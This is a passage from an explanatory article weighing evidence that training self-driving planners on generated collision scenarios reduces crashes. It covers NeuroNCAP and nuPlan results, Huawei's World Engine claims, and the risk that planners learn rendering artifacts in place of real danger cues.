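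They also ran closed-loop tests on ten scenes in a modified version of HUGSIM. The results for UniAD depended heavily on the share of training samples from the altered set:

| Measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop collision rate | 19.3% | 17.6% | 18.1% | 17.0% | 16.9% |
| Closed-loop driving score | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| Closed-loop no-collision score | 0.749 | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.574 |

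The mixture with the fewest open-loop collisions had the worst no-collision score in closed loop. One possible cause is that the new training included no views from halfway through a swerve, so a planner that had learned to start evading soon reached positions the training hadn't covered. The other two planners had their best driving scores with the 50% mixture. But with only ten scenes, picking the best of four mixtures probably exaggerates the gain.

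Ordinary driving didn't clearly get worse in the open-loop tests. On the original test scenes, all three planners collided slightly less often than their controls, and their distance from the human driver's position after three seconds changed by at most 6 cm. Xie and colleagues report no test with a real vehicle.

### A test in someone else's simulator

Theocharous and colleagues trained UniAD and SparseDrive on 100 generated scenarios mixed with 100 real nuScenes scenes, and then tested them in NeuroNCAP. NeuroNCAP has its own renderer and its own hand-designed encounters, so this is a more independent test than AdvSim's or RiskStage's main ones. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths. The researchers added nine evasive paths to its original 18, and tested the longer list both before and after training:

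| Planner | Frontal | Stationary | Side | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, trained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, more paths only | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, more paths and training | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive's large improvement can't come from extra caution alone, because braking doesn't prevent NeuroNCAP's frontal collisions, which fell by 18 points. The longer list of paths made results worse until the planner had trained with it. Detection of the target vehicle improved only from 93.5% to 96.7%, so better perception probably explains little of the gain.

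Theocharous and colleagues chose the version of SparseDrive from the second of five training rounds because its closed-loop performance peaked there. They apparently measured that peak on the same benchmark they used for the final test, which favours a good result. They also report no results for a version trained on the 100 real scenes alone, and AdvSim's control shows that such a comparison can matter a lot.

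SparseDrive's ordinary driving seems to have got worse. On real nuScenes recordings, its average distance from the human driver's position after three seconds rose from 0.95 m to 1.62 m, and its collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. This is a big change for a planner that spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic, although a different path isn't necessarily more dangerous.

After training on generated scenes, UniAD kept its performance on real recordings but barely improved in NeuroNCAP. Its distance from the example path after three seconds did fall from 16.77 m to 1.99 m on 20 held-out generated scenarios. Before this training, UniAD was already 7.18 m off after one second, compared with 0.63 m for SparseDrive. Such a large early error suggests that something about the generated data caused errors in UniAD, and that much of the training corrected these instead of teaching it to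 avoid collisions.

### Where the 45% comes from

In a September 2026 talk, Andreas Geiger, who worked on World Engine, presented it as reducing collisions by 45%. KE:SAI's summary of the talk doesn't say where this was measured. The paper gives the figure as 45.5%, and only for rare cut-ins in simulation. Huawei's engineers ran 643 of these scenarios in closed loop, with the driving software on the computer used in its production cars, and counted collisions before and after training.

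Other collisions fell less. In 1,206 rare interactions, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% and collisions at intersections by 24.1%. In 10,986 common scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and collisions with static objects by 20.0%. There was therefore no sign that ordinary driving got worse.

Huawei's system had already trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. It then received extra training, called post-training, on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. The reported results compare the system only before and after post-training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the generated clips. *World Engine* also doesn't say whether Huawei's test simulator uses the same renderer as the training scenes.

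A smaller experiment on the public nuPlan recordings has better controls. It tested 288 difficult moments, each for four seconds, in the same simulator used for training but with different recordings. A run succeeded if the car neither collided through its own fault nor left the road. Progress is a score out of 100:

| Extra training | Successful runs | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
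| Ordinary logs | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare logs | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Simulated replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Closed-loop runs in rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Closed-loop runs with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Training on simulated replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method, but progress fell by 30%, probably because the system learned to avoid trouble by slowing down or stopping. The full method has a real advantage over the replays because it didn't reduce progress. Further training on ordinary or rare logs didn't raise the success rate, so the improvement isn't just the result of changing a system and retesting it on its old failures.

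On the real recorded images, however, the generated scenes barely improved the open-loop driving score. For rare moments, the score rose from 47.1 to 59.2 with rare logs alone and to 59.8 with the full method. For ordinary scenes, it rose from 85.6 to 88.5 and 88.9, respectively. The main evidence for the generated scenes therefore comes from the simulator that produced them. The closed-loop gains may still be real, because an open-loop test can't measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes.

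According to the talk, World Engine also replaces 14 times more training data. That number comes from extrapolating a curve measured on 12,000 to 103,000 scenes. The starting system had used about 50,000 scenes, so 14 times as many would be around 700,000, far more than the researchers tested.

Huawei tested the system on the road, over about 200 km in Shanghai. The original version needed one safety intervention, when it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane, and the retrained version needed none. If the true rate were one intervention per 200 km for both versions, the retrained one would have a 37% chance of needing none over that distance ($e^{-1} \approx 0.37$). Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 600 km, even if the original rate were known exactly. The result is encouraging, but the drive was too short to confirm a 45% fall in any measure.

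### Learning the simulator instead of the road

A system can also lower its collision rate in simulation by learning to recognise sensor artifacts. *CARLA-GS* (2026) describes tearing in rendered vehicles, especially nearby ones that the cameras recorded poorly, so the dangerous vehicle in a generated scene tends to be the one that looks torn. If every torn-looking van in the training data cuts in and every clean one stays at the kerb, the system can avoid every collision with a van by braking only for the torn-looking ones. It would pass any test that used the same renderer, but fail to brake for a real van that cuts in.

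A planner might also use other clues to detect danger. RiskStage corrects lighting and colour with a network that it runs only on images in which the inserted vehicle is large enough to matter and on a few earlier ones, so traces of that network could reveal that danger is near. The CriticalScenes training mix uses real images for ordinary scenes and rendered images for all dangerous ones, so a planner could learn to be evasive whenever an image looks rendered. Even NeuroNCAP, an independent benchmark, would reward this behaviour, because every encounter in it is both rendered and dangerous.

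Neither study tests whether its planners use these clues, but driving systems do learn such shortcuts. According to KE:SAI's summary of Fail2Drive, a benchmark that adds new objects and situations to familiar CARLA routes, leading systems had memorised how to avoid known obstacles but ignored new ones.

Better rendering removes some of the clues. *CARLA-GS* replaces badly recorded nearby vehicles with more complete 3D models, and *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds shadows under inserted vehicles. *REAP* (2026) provides some evidence from a real car that rendering quality matters. Its parking system worked substantially better on the car when trained in a Gaussian reconstruction than when trained in CARLA or a mesh reconstruction, and the versions trained with cruder images perceived their surroundings noticeably worse. However, parking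 is slow and involves few of the close encounters that produce the worst artifacts.

Engineers can also make the clues useless by putting the same rendered van into harmless scenes, where it stays parked or pulls out well behind the ego vehicle. The van then looks equally odd whether or not it is dangerous, so the system has to judge the danger from the van's motion. The ordinary scenes in RiskStage's mixtures are rendered too, but they contain no inserted vehicles, so only some of the clues become useless.
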